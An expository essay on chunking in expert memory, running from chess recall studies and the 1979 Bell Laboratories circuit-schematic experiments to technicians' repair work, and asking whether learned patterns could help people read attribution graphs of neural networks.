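# Chunking in skilled reading of circuit diagrams, and whether it could help people read neural-network graphs

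## Schematics, chunks and the question for interpretability

A schematic is a drawing of an electronic circuit that uses standard symbols for components and lines for the connections between them. Experiments published in 1979 found that skilled electronics technicians who saw a schematic for a few seconds could redraw a good part of it from memory, and that they tended to redraw it in groups of symbols that do one job together. Psychologists call such a group a chunk, meaning a set of elements that a person has learned to recognise and handle as one unit. Much of what they know about chunks in skilled people comes from research on chess.

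Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They can now draw part of a network's computation as a graph, but the graphs are often too large for anyone to take in. A stock of learned patterns helps technicians read schematics, but whether one would help people read these graphs is an open question. The direct evidence comes from chess players and technicians, so any extension to neural networks is an inference.

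### Reading a power supply

Most electronic equipment runs on direct current, which flows one way, but a wall socket delivers alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A power supply turns alternating current into steady direct current. The schematic of a simple one might have eleven symbols: an alternating-current source, a transformer (two coils side by side), four diodes in a diamond, then a capacitor, a coil and another capacitor, and at the end a resistor and a Zener diode.

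Someone who knows the symbols but little else has to trace this part by part. The transformer lowers the voltage. A diode lets current through in only one direction. When the top of the transformer's output is positive, current passes through one diode, out into the rest of the circuit, and back through the diode on the opposite side of the diamond. Half a cycle later the other two diodes conduct. Either way the current leaves by the same corner of the diamond, which is the purpose of the arrangement, though no label marks it. The capacitors charge while the voltage is high and discharge as it falls, and the coil opposes sudden changes in current. The resistor takes up excess voltage, while the Zener diode holds the voltage across itself nearly constant.

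An experienced reader sees a source, a rectifier, a filter and a regulator. The diamond of diodes is the rectifier, which outputs direct current in pulses. The capacitors and the coil are the filter, which smooths the pulses. The resistor and the Zener diode are the regulator, which keeps the output steady. Each of these is a functional unit, a set of components that together do one job in a circuit. The US Army training circular *The Basic Power Supply* and the US Navy course chapter *Solid State Power Supplies* both teach this division, though they start from the transformer rather than the source. According to *Power Supply Blocks*, a page from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, this division underlies both design and troubleshooting, and it has stayed the same while the parts inside the blocks changed from separate components to integrated circuits.

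The second way of reading makes faults easier to find. A technician who measures pulses at the output can go straight to the filter. Reading the diagram this way also leaves four things to remember instead of eleven.

### Chunks and short-term memory

The difference between four and eleven matters because short-term memory, which holds what a person has in mind for a few seconds, has little room. Long-term memory, which stores what people have learned, is much less limited. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven chunks. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are six chunks to someone who has never heard of the FBI or the CIA, but two to someone who knows both.

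Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, define a chunk more strictly, as a symbol in long-term memory, with parts and properties, that a person can retrieve in a single act of recognition. On this account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which leads to the contents in long-term memory. Practice therefore increases the amount of information behind each label, while the number of labels in short-term memory stays about the same.

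### The five-second chessboard

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out why some chess players choose better moves. He expected strong players to search further ahead, but found no large differences in how deeply they searched or how many moves they considered. They did differ from weaker players on a memory test, in which de Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it on another board. According to Gobet's summary in *Expert Memory* (1998), de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after seeing the position for 2 to 5 seconds, and the weakest player barely 50%.

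That result fits the idea of chunks but doesn't show where one chunk ends and the next begins. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for these boundaries by timing when players put down each piece. They tested a master, a strong club player (class A in the American ratings) and a beginner. They hypothesized that players would place the pieces from one chunk in quick succession, then pause while they recalled the next chunk.

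Chase and Simon ran a second task to learn how long a pause had to be to mark a boundary between chunks. The players copied a position that stayed in view on a neighbouring board. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance, so each new glance marked a boundary. Pieces placed after the same glance seldom came more than 2 seconds apart. When a player looked back at the board between two pieces, the gap averaged about 3 seconds. Chase and Simon took 2 seconds as the dividing line and applied it to the memory task.

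The dividing line between short and long gaps could still have been arbitrary, so they checked whether it matched how the pieces were related on the board. For each pair of pieces placed one after the other, they recorded whether one attacked or defended the other, and whether the two were on adjacent squares, the same colour or the same type. Pairs with short gaps had several of these relations far more often than expected by chance, while pairs with long gaps were much more like random pairs from the board. The pattern of relations for short gaps in the memory task correlated at 0.89 with the pattern within single glances in the copying task. This is the study's best evidence that the pauses measure something real, because glances and pauses are quite different behaviours.

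After one five-second look at a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. Some of those positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of being unable to make sense of them. On quieter positions, the scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine quiet positions as known games, but recalled them only slightly better than the rest (83% against 79%). The master's advantage came from familiarity with parts of positions. Of the master's 77 chunks of two or more pieces, 60 were of three types: chains of pawns, a castled king with its defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

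When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped on any board, so the master's skill depended on arrangements that turn up in actual play.

If everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, the master should have recalled bigger chunks than the beginner, but not more of them. In the middle games the master's first chunk was bigger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, but the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might be organising chunks into something larger, or filling in pieces from general knowledge of where they usually stand.

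### From chunking theory to templates

These experiments led to the perceptual chunking theory. According to the theory, over years of play and study a player stores a great many patterns of pieces, called chunks, in long-term memory, each taking about 8 seconds to learn. When a familiar pattern appears on the board, a quick series of perceptual tests leads to the stored chunk, which can bring to mind a promising move as well as the position of the pieces. The theory thus explains how masters "see" a good move before calculating anything.

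Researchers have used computer simulations to estimate that a chess master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and writers usually quote 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 2,500 might be enough if a player could recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this by showing players mirror images of real positions. Recall got worse, which suggests that players tie chunks to particular squares and supports the larger number. Circuit chunks may well depend less on location, since a rectifier has the same function wherever it is drawn on the page.

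The result on random boards turned out to be slightly wrong, because stronger players do have a small advantage on them. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used such boards, mostly as a control. In 12 of them the strongest group remembered more than the weakest, though the difference was usually too small for a single experiment to detect. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the distance from a good club player to a master, remembered about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Chunking theory predicts a small advantage on random boards, because shuffled pieces sometimes form a familiar pattern by accident, and a player who knows more patterns is more likely to know that one. Theories that attribute expertise to a general understanding of the position have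 more trouble explaining the advantage, because a random position offers nothing of that sort to understand.

In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked beyond chess to music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall of this material was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that went unpublished. A miscellaneous category had only three samples, one of which used diagrams with shuffled labels. Its correlation was 0.24, but the margin of error included zero. So scrambling removes most of an expert's advantage but usually not all of it, and the evidence on diagrams is thin.

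Experiments with interruptions raised a more serious difficulty for the original theory. Several experimenters gave players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and this did little harm to their recall. If players held the position only in short-term memory, the task should have erased much of it. They must be storing some of the position in long-term memory within seconds, much faster than the theory's 8 seconds per chunk allows.

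Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon answered with template theory. A chunk that a player meets often enough develops into a template, a larger stored pattern with a fixed core and open slots for the parts that vary. A template for a common opening might have the pawns and the castled king in its core and a slot for the square where a bishop ends up. Learning a template is slow, but filling a slot takes only seconds, and whatever fills it is held in long-term memory because the template is already there. Templates also lead players to plans and typical moves. The theory limits visual short-term memory to three items, which fits a general fall in estimates of short-term memory capacity. Donald Broadbent proposed three chunks in 1975, and Nelson Cowan proposed four in 2001.

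With fewer items, the chunks have to be bigger than those Chase and Simon found. Their master was out of practice, and their players moved real pieces, so a run was limited to the pieces a hand could hold. In 1998 Gobet and Simon used a computer display and more players. They found the same 2-second boundary, and masters produced larger and fewer chunks. Gobet and Clarkson then gave the same 12 people both versions of the task in *Chunks in expert memory*. In most cases they recalled no more than three chunks, and some masters' chunks had as many as 15 pieces on the screen.

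Pauses are still an imprecise way to identify chunks. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them consecutively on two separate attempts, however long it took. For one participant, this gave a single chunk of six pieces where the pause method had found three. Among 25 rated players, the largest chunk was bigger for those with higher ratings. This is useful support because Ericsson co-developed a rival theory, in which experts build retrieval structures in long-term memory and don't need a small fixed store. Gobet, who helped develop template theory, compared it with Ericsson's theory and two others and judged that template theory fitted the chess data best. The dispute is over how experts get around the limits of short-term memory; the finding that strong players recall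 larger familiar groups is much better supported.

### Graphs of a neural network's computation

A feature is a unit of a neural network's activity that responds to a describable property of the input or output, such as a mention of Texas. An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, and the other nodes represent the prompt's words, the candidate outputs and the part of the computation that the features don't capture. Each edge represents the estimated influence of one node on another. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the strength of an edge from a feature is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection.

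*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a graph for a small language model completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active and feed features that promote the answer "Austin", while other paths run straight from Dallas to Austin. Described this way, the graph is as easy to follow as the power supply.

Researchers prune the full graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold this way and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much to interpret all at once. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) worked with graphs of about 80 nodes after heavy pruning and about 585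 after lighter pruning. They say that annotating one by hand, including sorting features into labelled groups called supernodes, takes up to one or two hours. For an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports medians of 310 and 493 nodes after pruning, depending on which part of the model the graph explains.

Researchers might be able to learn recurring patterns that let them read more of such a graph at once, as a technician reads four diodes as a rectifier. The chess results suggest that the patterns would have to recur, and that the same reader would have to see them often enough to learn them. Neither is certain for attribution graphs, because each one records a single run of the model on a single prompt, which Lindsey and colleagues call an "execution trace", and may not show a general method that the model uses elsewhere. Even if readers did learn such patterns, three chunks of 15 elements,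 about the best that chess masters have managed, would cover only 45 nodes, less than a tenth of a graph of 585. A reader would have to study the graph one region at a time, or learn patterns made of smaller patterns.

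## Recalling circuit drawings: the 1979 Bell Laboratories experiments

In *Chunking in Recall of Symbolic Drawings* (1979), Dennis Egan and Barry Schwartz of Bell Laboratories, an American research centre, applied the methods of chess research to electronics. Their three experiments tested whether technicians remember schematics in chunks, and whether those chunks match groups of components that do a job together. These experiments are still the most direct evidence on the question.

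Participants looked at a schematic for several seconds and then filled in its symbols on an answer sheet that already showed the wiring. They had to remember where each symbol went, but not how the symbols were connected.

Chase and Simon had used pauses to find the boundaries between chunks, whereas Egan and Schwartz used functional units. They defined a recall chunk as a run of symbols from the same unit that a person filled in consecutively. Suppose someone rebuilding the power supply described earlier fills in three of the four diodes, then a capacitor, then the last diode. That counts as three recall chunks, of three symbols, one and one, even if the person thinks of the four diodes as a single thing. Recall chunks depend on the order of recall, so they can be smaller than the units in the person's memory.

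### One technician and 36 drawings

The first experiment had a single participant, a skilled technician, who began by labelling the functional units in the drawings. Three months later, Egan and Schwartz showed the technician 36 drawings for 10 seconds each and tested recall after each one. The delay reduced the chance that the technician would recall symbols in groups only because of having just sorted them that way. The scoring used the technician's own labels rather than textbook definitions of where each unit begins and ends.

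The technician got 58% of the symbols right. Going from one symbol to the next took an average of 5.0 seconds within a functional unit and 5.8 seconds between units. The error rate was 0.11 within units and 0.21 between them.

A step between units took only 16% longer than a step within one, whereas chess players paused much longer between chunks than within them. Filling in a symbol probably takes longer than putting down a chess piece, and the technician could have been thinking about the next symbol meanwhile, which would hide part of the pause. The errors are stronger evidence of chunking, since a step into a new unit was nearly twice as likely to go wrong as a step within one.

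Recall chunks averaged 3.19 symbols at the start of a drawing and 1.82 later. The rectifier in the power supply has four diodes, so even the early chunks were smaller on average than one rectifier. Some of the later chunks must have been single symbols, since their average was below two.

### Nearness on the page and the bogus groups

Components that do one job usually sit next to each other in a schematic. Someone who knew nothing about rectifiers and worked across the page would therefore often fill in several diodes in a row, and the scoring would count that as chunking by function. The recall chunks may also shrink because few symbols are left in any unit towards the end, so the last runs have to be short however the person remembers them.

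To check whether group size and the closeness of symbols could explain the results, Egan and Schwartz scored the same data again using bogus groups. These matched the real functional units in both respects, but the symbols in each bogus group shared no function. If size and closeness were enough to produce the results, the bogus groups should have produced them too.

The power supply's eleven symbols form four functional units: the source with its transformer (two symbols), the rectifier (four), the filter (three) and the regulator (two). A bogus division into groups of the same sizes might put the source, the transformer and two diodes together, then the other two diodes, then the first capacitor and the coil, and finally the second capacitor, the resistor and the Zener diode. Someone who fills in the symbols from left to right takes ten steps, seven of which stay inside a group under either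 division. Someone who recalls the symbols in random order has a one in five chance of starting with two from the same group, also under either division. Only a person who follows the functions will stay inside the real units more often than inside the bogus ones.

The real units did better than the bogus groups, and Egan and Schwartz concluded that neither nearness nor the statistics of group size could account for the chunking. This is the most important control in the paper, because without it the first experiment would give little evidence about function. But it doesn't remove every visual cue. Four diodes in a diamond make a distinctive shape that a person could remember without knowing what it is for, and a bogus group of the same size and closeness would usually lack such a shape.

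Layout strongly affects how technicians begin a drawing. In *An Analysis of First Impression in the Reading of Electrical Schematic Diagrams*, Burroughs, Hoag and Dorris (1980) tested 15 US Air Force technicians, five at each of three skill ratings. The ten schematics, taken from technical manuals and design handbooks, had between 11 and 31 components. In the memory task, a technician saw a schematic for 12 seconds and then redrew it on blank paper. In the copying task, the schematic lay inside a folder, and the technician could open the folder as often as necessary but couldn't see the original and the copy at once.

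Burroughs and colleagues looked at the first component each technician drew. In the memory task, it was in the upper left quarter of the page in 118 of 150 drawings, compared with 31 expected from the spread of components over the page. It was on the outer edge of the circuit in 134 drawings, compared with an expected 114. For all ten schematics, the most common first component was the same in both tasks. People evidently have a habitual place to start, much as they do with a page of text.

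Function may also have played a part. Technicians began with an active component, one that contributes energy, in 47 of the 150 memory drawings. Based on the number of such components, about eight would be expected. But the energy source is often on the left of a schematic, so position could explain some of the difference.

The same study gives some support to Egan and Schwartz's account of chunking. Technicians drew the first component as part of a group, rather than alone, in 127 of the 150 memory drawings and 107 of the 150 copies. Burroughs and colleagues identified groups from the timing of recall and from glances at the original, as Chase and Simon had, but didn't check whether the groups matched functional units. Their results therefore show that technicians took in several components together, but not why they grouped them that way.

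In a conventionally drawn schematic, grouping components by layout often gives the same groups as grouping them by function. Geiselman, Samet and Wickens suggested in *Mental Representation of Circuit Diagrams* (1983) that this was one reason technicians of different skill levels overlapped so much in how they organised their recall.

### Technicians and novices on real and random drawings

Results from one technician can't show whether chunking is related to skill, so Egan and Schwartz compared six technicians with six novices in the second experiment. Participants worked with real drawings, drawings with randomly placed symbols, and drawings they had never seen, for which they had only the answer sheet.

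The technicians recalled more of the real drawings than the novices did, but not more of the random ones. As with chess, this counts against explaining the advantage by better general memory. It also counts against faster recognition of individual symbols, such as resistors or diodes, because the random drawings contained the same symbols. The advantage depended on the symbols being arranged as they would be in a working circuit.

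The engineering researcher Vicente cites this as a replication of the chess result. Geiselman and colleagues describe a similar finding by Badre in 1979 with displays of battlefield situations. Military experts remembered plausible displays much better than novices did, but not random ones. The experts recalled units according to how the units worked together.

With only 12 people, though, a small advantage on random drawings could easily have gone unnoticed. A correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so an effect of the size typical in Sala and Gobet's review would be missed more often than not.

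There is also some reason to expect technicians to have a small advantage on randomised drawings. The correlation in that review was highest for music, at 0.69, and Sala and Gobet think this is because the scrambled music wasn't very random. Some of the experiments used just five notes with nine possible positions each, whereas a random chessboard has 20 to 25 pieces on 64 squares. On Egan and Schwartz's answer sheets, the printed wiring fixed the positions and only the symbols varied, so familiar combinations could well have turned up by chance. The safe conclusion is that randomising the drawings removed most of the technicians' advantage.

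### The guessing objection

The technicians also did better than the novices on drawings that neither group had seen. They couldn't have remembered those drawings, so they must have worked out likely symbols from the wiring. Four gaps in a diamond, for example, probably hold diodes. If technicians can do this for a drawing they never saw, they can also do it for the parts of a drawing they saw and forgot.

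The possible effect on the scores is large. Let *m* be the share of symbols that a person remembers and *g* the share of the others that the person guesses correctly. The person's score is then

*p* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*.

A technician and a novice who remember the same amount of a drawing could still score differently if the technician is better at guessing the rest. In an invented example, both remember 40% of the drawing. The technician guesses 30% of the rest correctly and scores 58%, while the novice guesses 10% correctly and scores 46%, 12 percentage points lower.

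Solving the equation for *m* gives a correction for guessing: *m* = (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). The unseen drawings give an estimate of *g*, but it is probably too low, because a technician who remembers two diodes and a smoothing capacitor has far more information for guessing the rest than one who has only the wiring. The correction does not account for this effect of memory on guessing.

The random drawings don't show whether the technicians' advantage came from larger chunks or better guesses either. Shuffling the symbols breaks up familiar groups, but it also makes the wiring useless as a guide to what should go in each gap. Technicians should therefore lose their advantage on random drawings under both explanations.

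Egan and Schwartz included the unseen drawings in the experiment to address this objection. After further analyses of their data, they concluded that more sophisticated guessing did not account for the technicians' better recall. They also suggested using recognition tests to separate memory from guessing. Their analyses make it less likely that the technicians were only guessing, but it is harder to tell how much of their advantage was memory, since an educated guess and a half-remembered symbol look the same on an answer sheet.

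Chess researchers have faced a simpler version of the problem, in which strong players might score higher because they place more pieces on the board, right or wrong. Sala and Gobet report that Schultetus and Charness tested this by taking wrongly placed pieces into account, and that the stronger players still did better on random boards. This check corrects for extra guesses but not for a skilled person's ability to guess more intelligently.

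A recognition test can control for intelligent guesses. The experimenter shows a diagram, later shows either the same diagram or a slightly changed one, and asks whether it is the same. If both versions are equally plausible, knowing what a sensible diagram looks like doesn't help the participant answer.

Feil and Mestre ran a test of this kind in *Expert-Novice Differences on a Recognition Memory Test of Physics Diagrams*. The experts were 18 graduate students who had taught introductory physics, and the novices were 18 students, most of whom had never taken a college physics course. Feil and Mestre made 20 pairs of simple diagrams. In ten pairs, the two diagrams differed in their physics, such as the angle of a force on a block. In the other ten, they differed only in appearance, for instance because a round block and a square one had swapped places.

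Each person saw one diagram from every pair for 10 seconds and described it aloud. After five minutes of addition problems, the person saw 20 diagrams, eight the same as before and 12 the other version, and judged each as old or new. Feil and Mestre scored these answers with *d′*, which compares how often people say "old" to old diagrams with how often they say it to new ones. Someone who says "old" to 75% of the old diagrams and 33% of the new ones has a *d′* of 1.1. Someone who says it equally often to both has a *d′* of zero, so a tendency to answer "old" to any diagram doesn't raise the score.

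The experts were clearly better than the novices at noticing changes to the physics (p = .005). Their lead on changes of appearance was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = .062). The novices did better on two pairs, each showing blocks joined by a string over a double slope, hanging level in one version and unevenly in the other. The novices apparently noticed the symmetry, which doesn't affect how the blocks behave.

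So experts can have a real advantage in memory for diagrams, and it is greatest for details that matter to how the pictured system works. But Feil and Mestre weren't measuring chunks, and most of their examples were mechanical. Some novices were so unfamiliar with the few circuit diagrams that one described a simple resistor circuit as a "heart monitor". The experts may also have remembered their own descriptions of the pictures. For the physics pairs, their descriptions fitted only one of the two versions more often than the novices' did, and people who had given such a description almost always rejected the other version later. Nobody appears to have tested technicians in the same way with two plausible versions of a schematic.

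### More time made larger chunks

In the third experiment, Egan and Schwartz gave 24 students 5, 10 or 15 seconds to study each drawing. With more time, the students recalled larger chunks, but not more of them.

This is hard to explain with the simplest version of perceptual chunking, in which a person recognises a ready-made pattern and puts its label into short-term memory. On that view, a person given 15 seconds instead of 5 should recognise more chunks, until short-term memory is full, but the chunks should stay about the same size.

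A more complex version of chunking theory can explain the result. Learning a new chunk takes an estimated 8 to 10 seconds, so Sala and Gobet apply the predictions of chunking theories mainly to shorter exposures. Students who had 15 seconds could learn something new about the drawing as well as recognise what they already knew. Templates, which Gobet and Simon proposed for chess long after the circuit experiments, offer another explanation. A student who has already recalled a template can use the extra seconds to fill its slots, which adds symbols without adding chunks.

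The scoring may also have contributed. A schematic has a limited number of functional units. If the students remembered at least one symbol from most of the units after 5 seconds, most of the extra symbols they remembered after 15 seconds would have to belong to those same units. The recall chunks could then grow in size but hardly in number, even if the students were remembering individual symbols. The size of this effect depends on how many units the students missed at the shortest exposure.

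### Conceptual chunking

Egan and Schwartz proposed their own account, conceptual chunking, in which a technician first works out what type of circuit the whole drawing shows. Geiselman and colleagues mention Egan and Schwartz's observation that experts can quickly tell that a drawing is, for example, "some sort of power supply". The technician then uses knowledge of that type to think of the parts it is likely to have, and checks each one against their memory of the drawing.

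Suppose the technician has recognised a power supply. Power supplies usually have a rectifier, so the technician tries to recall one, faintly remembers several diodes near the left of the page, and draws them in. For the filter, the technician may remember two capacitors but be unsure what was between them. A coil and a resistor are both likely, and even a faint memory may be enough to choose.

This fits much of what the experiments found. Moving to another functional unit takes longer and produces more errors because the technician has to think of the next unit and find it in memory. Symbols that belong to no obvious unit are recalled late and in short runs. Extra study time gives the technician more details to check, so each unit comes back more complete. A random drawing belongs to no type of circuit, so the technician has nothing to generate parts from.

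Conceptual chunking also changes the guessing objection, because it makes an intelligent guess a normal step in remembering. The objection now depends on how strictly the technician checks the guess against a memory of the drawing. A technician who checks strictly is recalling the drawing with the help of knowledge, but one who checks loosely will fill in what such circuits usually contain. That would go unnoticed on a typical drawing but cause errors on an unusual one. A good test of this account would be to show technicians power supplies with one odd component and see how often they replace it with the usual one.

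Perceptual chunking works in the opposite direction. Small groups of symbols trigger stored patterns directly, so a technician could recognise a rectifier in an unfamiliar device without knowing what the whole circuit is. Conceptual chunking would make this harder, because it starts from the type of circuit.

Later researchers haven't always distinguished the two accounts. In *Problem Solving with Diagrams*, Lane, Cheng and Gobet cite the 1979 experiments in support of perceptual chunking, the account that Egan and Schwartz wanted to revise. The citation has some basis, since perceptual chunking predicts recall in small groups, which the first experiment found. But the accounts disagree about what triggers recall of a group, and the order in which people fill in symbols provides little evidence about that.

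A more direct test is to give people the category in advance. In *Role of High-Level Knowledge in Memory for Chess Positions* (1993), Cooke, Atlas and colleagues gave experienced chess players a general description of a position either before or after they saw it. They reasoned that if abstract knowledge helps players take in a position, the description should help more when it comes first. Sala and Gobet list this work among the explanations of expert memory that rely on high-level knowledge. Such explanations can't on their own account for experts' small advantage on random boards.

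More recent evidence from chess suggests that both kinds of knowledge matter. Lane and Chang tested 79 players and found a correlation of 0.67 between what the players knew about chess and how well they remembered positions. Knowledge still accounted for 16% of the differences in memory after Lane and Chang allowed for experience. *Knowledge is still power*, a Psychonomic Society commentary, compares their work with CHREST, a computer model that learns patterns of pieces from examples. The model reproduces most human results, but it can't use ideas that don't correspond to a fixed pattern of pieces, such as a "bad bishop", which has little scope to move. "Rectifier" may be a similar idea, since engineers can build one with one, two or four diodes.

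The 1979 results suggest that knowledge of whole circuits plays some role in reading schematics, but they don't show that it comes first. The distinction matters in practice for reading neural-network graphs, though this is an inference. If perceptual chunking is enough, researchers could start by learning small motifs and recognise them in any attribution graph. If conceptual chunking is right, they would also need to know the main types of computation a model carries out and the parts that each type usually has. Electronics students can learn the equivalent for circuits from textbooks, because people designed the circuits.

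### Wiring and sample size

The printed wiring is the most serious limit on what these experiments can show about understanding a circuit. Participants could score full marks by putting the right symbols in the right gaps, and Egan and Schwartz never tested whether participants remembered the connections. Yet what a component does depends on its connections. A capacitor connected across the output of a power supply smooths the voltage, while the same capacitor placed in the path of the current blocks direct current.

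Technicians may remember connections in chunks as well. Anyone who recalls "bridge rectifier" could reconstruct how the four diodes connect without memorising each line. In that case the experiments may have understated the technicians' advantage, since novices were given the wiring. But people may also remember which symbols go together much better than how they connect. Burroughs and colleagues had technicians draw everything on blank paper, which could have tested this, but their analysis covers only the first component.

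This gap matters a lot for attribution graphs, because researchers mostly want to know which features influence which. Evidence that people can remember groups of symbols is at best indirect evidence that they could keep track of those influences.

The samples were also small. The detailed evidence on timing and errors comes from one technician, who also decided where the functional units were. The comparison of skill levels used six people in each group, few enough that one or two unusual participants could shift an average noticeably. Technicians and novices also differ in age, motivation and familiarity with drawings. The skill difference on real drawings is easier to believe because it agrees with a large body of work on chess and other skills. Findings specific to circuits, such as the match between recall chunks and functional units, have less support from other studies.

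Nobody appears to have published a direct replication comparing technicians with novices on real and random schematics, with recall scored by function. Such a study would be fairly cheap to run today. Researchers could leave the wiring off the answer sheet for half of the drawings, and have several technicians mark the functional units independently to see how far they agree.

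## How technicians repair, alter and complete circuits

Technicians use a schematic to find out why a device has failed, or how to make it do something else. They seldom have to redraw one from memory. Knowing the common groups of components ought to help with repairs and alterations, but recall experiments can't show that it does. In 1978 the psychologist James Greeno similarly complained that researchers could explain how chess masters remember positions, but not how a large store of familiar patterns helps anyone solve problems.

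Geiselman and colleagues took up Greeno's point in a three-year programme that the US Office of Naval Research funded at Perceptronics, a Californian research company. Military training in fault-finding had a poor record, which a 1979 review attributed mainly to technicians' vague or incomplete idea of how the parts of their equipment relate to one another.

### Similar groups, different results

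In the first year, technicians of different skill levels reconstructed circuits from memory and divided them into groups of components. Skill made a fairly large difference to their speed and errors, but their groupings varied so much from person to person that the skill levels overlapped widely. Geiselman and colleagues thought the difference in grouping between skill levels would be small compared with the variation between individuals, even if a larger sample made it statistically significant.

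The drawings may have hidden a difference, since grouping by layout gives much the same result as grouping by function in a well-drawn schematic. Geiselman and colleagues predicted, but did not show, that experts would do better on badly drawn schematics because they could reorganise the circuit in their heads.

The overlap is some evidence against the idea that some technicians are better than others because they have better chunks. It doesn't refute the idea, since everyone in the study was a technician and may already have known the common groups. Two people can also remember the same group of components when only one of them knows what to do with it. Geiselman and colleagues argued that novices could practise memorising diagrams until they made hardly any errors and still not be experts. They suspected that the main difference between novices and experts was procedural knowledge, or knowing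 how to analyse and change a circuit.

### Three kinds of problem

The second-year study tested this with nine experts and twelve novices. The experts were working technicians with two to four years of college and an average of five years' experience. The novices came from Los Angeles trade schools that taught two-year electronics courses.

Geiselman and colleagues designed six circuits and drew three versions of each: one that worked, one with an error, and one with a functional unit missing. In the repair task, participants had to find and correct the error using a description of the symptoms. In the alteration task, they had to change what a working circuit did. In the completion task, they had to fill the gap so that the circuit would do a particular job. Everyone did each task once with an analogue circuit and once with a digital one, thinking aloud throughout.

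| Task | Workable solutions: experts | Novices | Minutes of study before starting: experts | Novices | Total minutes: experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 50% | 20% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Alteration | 100% | 20% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| Completion | 75% | 25% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 14.5 | 8.4 |

The experts did better on all three tasks. The completion task most resembles the earlier memory experiments, because the missing part was always one functional unit. But people in Egan and Schwartz's experiments only had to put symbols into printed wiring. In the completion task, they had to design a unit that would make the rest of the circuit work, and the novices succeeded a quarter of the time.

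It isn't clear how many attempts these percentages represent. With two circuits each, twelve novices would have made 24 attempts at every task and nine experts would have made 18, but neither 20% of 24 nor 75% of 18 is a whole number. The percentages probably come from fewer attempts, and if so, one more success or failure could change them a good deal. Geiselman and colleagues call the experts significantly better on every task but don't report a statistical test. The difference on alteration is still large enough to take seriously, but the data are too limited to show that experts and novices differ more on one task than another.

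### Planning was not enough

One of the principal investigators sorted the think-aloud transcripts into four types without knowing which came from experts. In "directed" transcripts, the person followed a plan with goals and if-then steps. In "re-directed" transcripts, the person also had a plan but decided it was wrong and tried another. The other two types were quick answers with no visible working, and trial and error. The sorting depended on one person's judgement, and the experts' vocabulary could have revealed who they were.

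Experts had a plan, original or revised, in 84% of their transcripts, and novices in 56%. Nearly all of this difference came from the alteration and completion tasks, which trade schools were less likely to have taught. Novices used trial and error in half of their alteration transcripts and 40% of their completion transcripts, and experts in 17% of each.

On the repair task, experts and novices worked in much the same way. Every expert transcript and 90% of the novice ones showed a plan, and nobody used trial and error. Yet the novices found a workable solution only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the experts. The novices had apparently learned how to approach a repair but didn't know enough to carry it out.

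This counts against the conclusion of Geiselman and colleagues that procedural knowledge is the main difference between skilled and unskilled technicians. In *A Theory of Plans for Electronic Circuits* (1977), the computer scientist Johan de Kleer mentions that students using SOPHIE, an electronics tutoring program, struggled mainly because they didn't understand how the circuit was meant to work, not because they lacked fault-finding strategies. This observation is informal, but it agrees with the repair results and the 1979 military review.

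### Dividing, labelling and tracing

The transcripts also showed that, before trying to solve anything, the experts divided the circuit into parts and used the problem description to label the important ones. They then traced the signal through the circuit, noting what happened to it. The novices looked over the circuit without any obvious system.

Geiselman and colleagues say that experts spent considerable time studying the circuit before they began, while novices began too early. The times in the table support the claim about novices only for the completion task, where experts studied the circuit for about two and a half minutes longer. On repair and alteration, both groups studied it for about three minutes, but the experts made better use of the time.

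Once they started, the experts set goals that led from the existing circuit to the one they wanted. After each change, they traced its effects through the circuit. Novices rarely checked the effects of individual changes, and sometimes didn't trace the effect of their whole solution.

To raise the output of the power supply described earlier from 5 to 12 volts, a technician has to replace the Zener diode, which sets the output voltage, with a 12-volt one. That may not be enough, because this regulator can only remove excess voltage, so the filter has to deliver more than 12 volts. If it doesn't, the technician must also change the transformer and make sure the capacitors can withstand the higher voltage. A reader who knows the four functional units can work through this unit by unit, which is much quicker than going symbol by symbol. But a reader could name all four units correctly and still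 replace only the Zener diode.

### The plan to teach the experts' habits

For the third year, Geiselman and colleagues turned these habits into written guidelines and planned to test them on first-year trade-school students. Before trying to solve the problem, one group would answer general questions about a circuit: what it is for, what its inputs, outputs and controls are, how the signal gets from input to output, which components act together, where those groups of components meet, and what happens to the output when an input or a control changes. A second group would answer questions written for the particular circuit. A control group would only become familiar with the drawing, for example by listing its parts or copying it.

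No results seem to have been published, so we don't know whether the guidelines worked, or even whether the test took place. The test could have shown how much of the experts' advantage was a habit that students can learn from a page of instructions.

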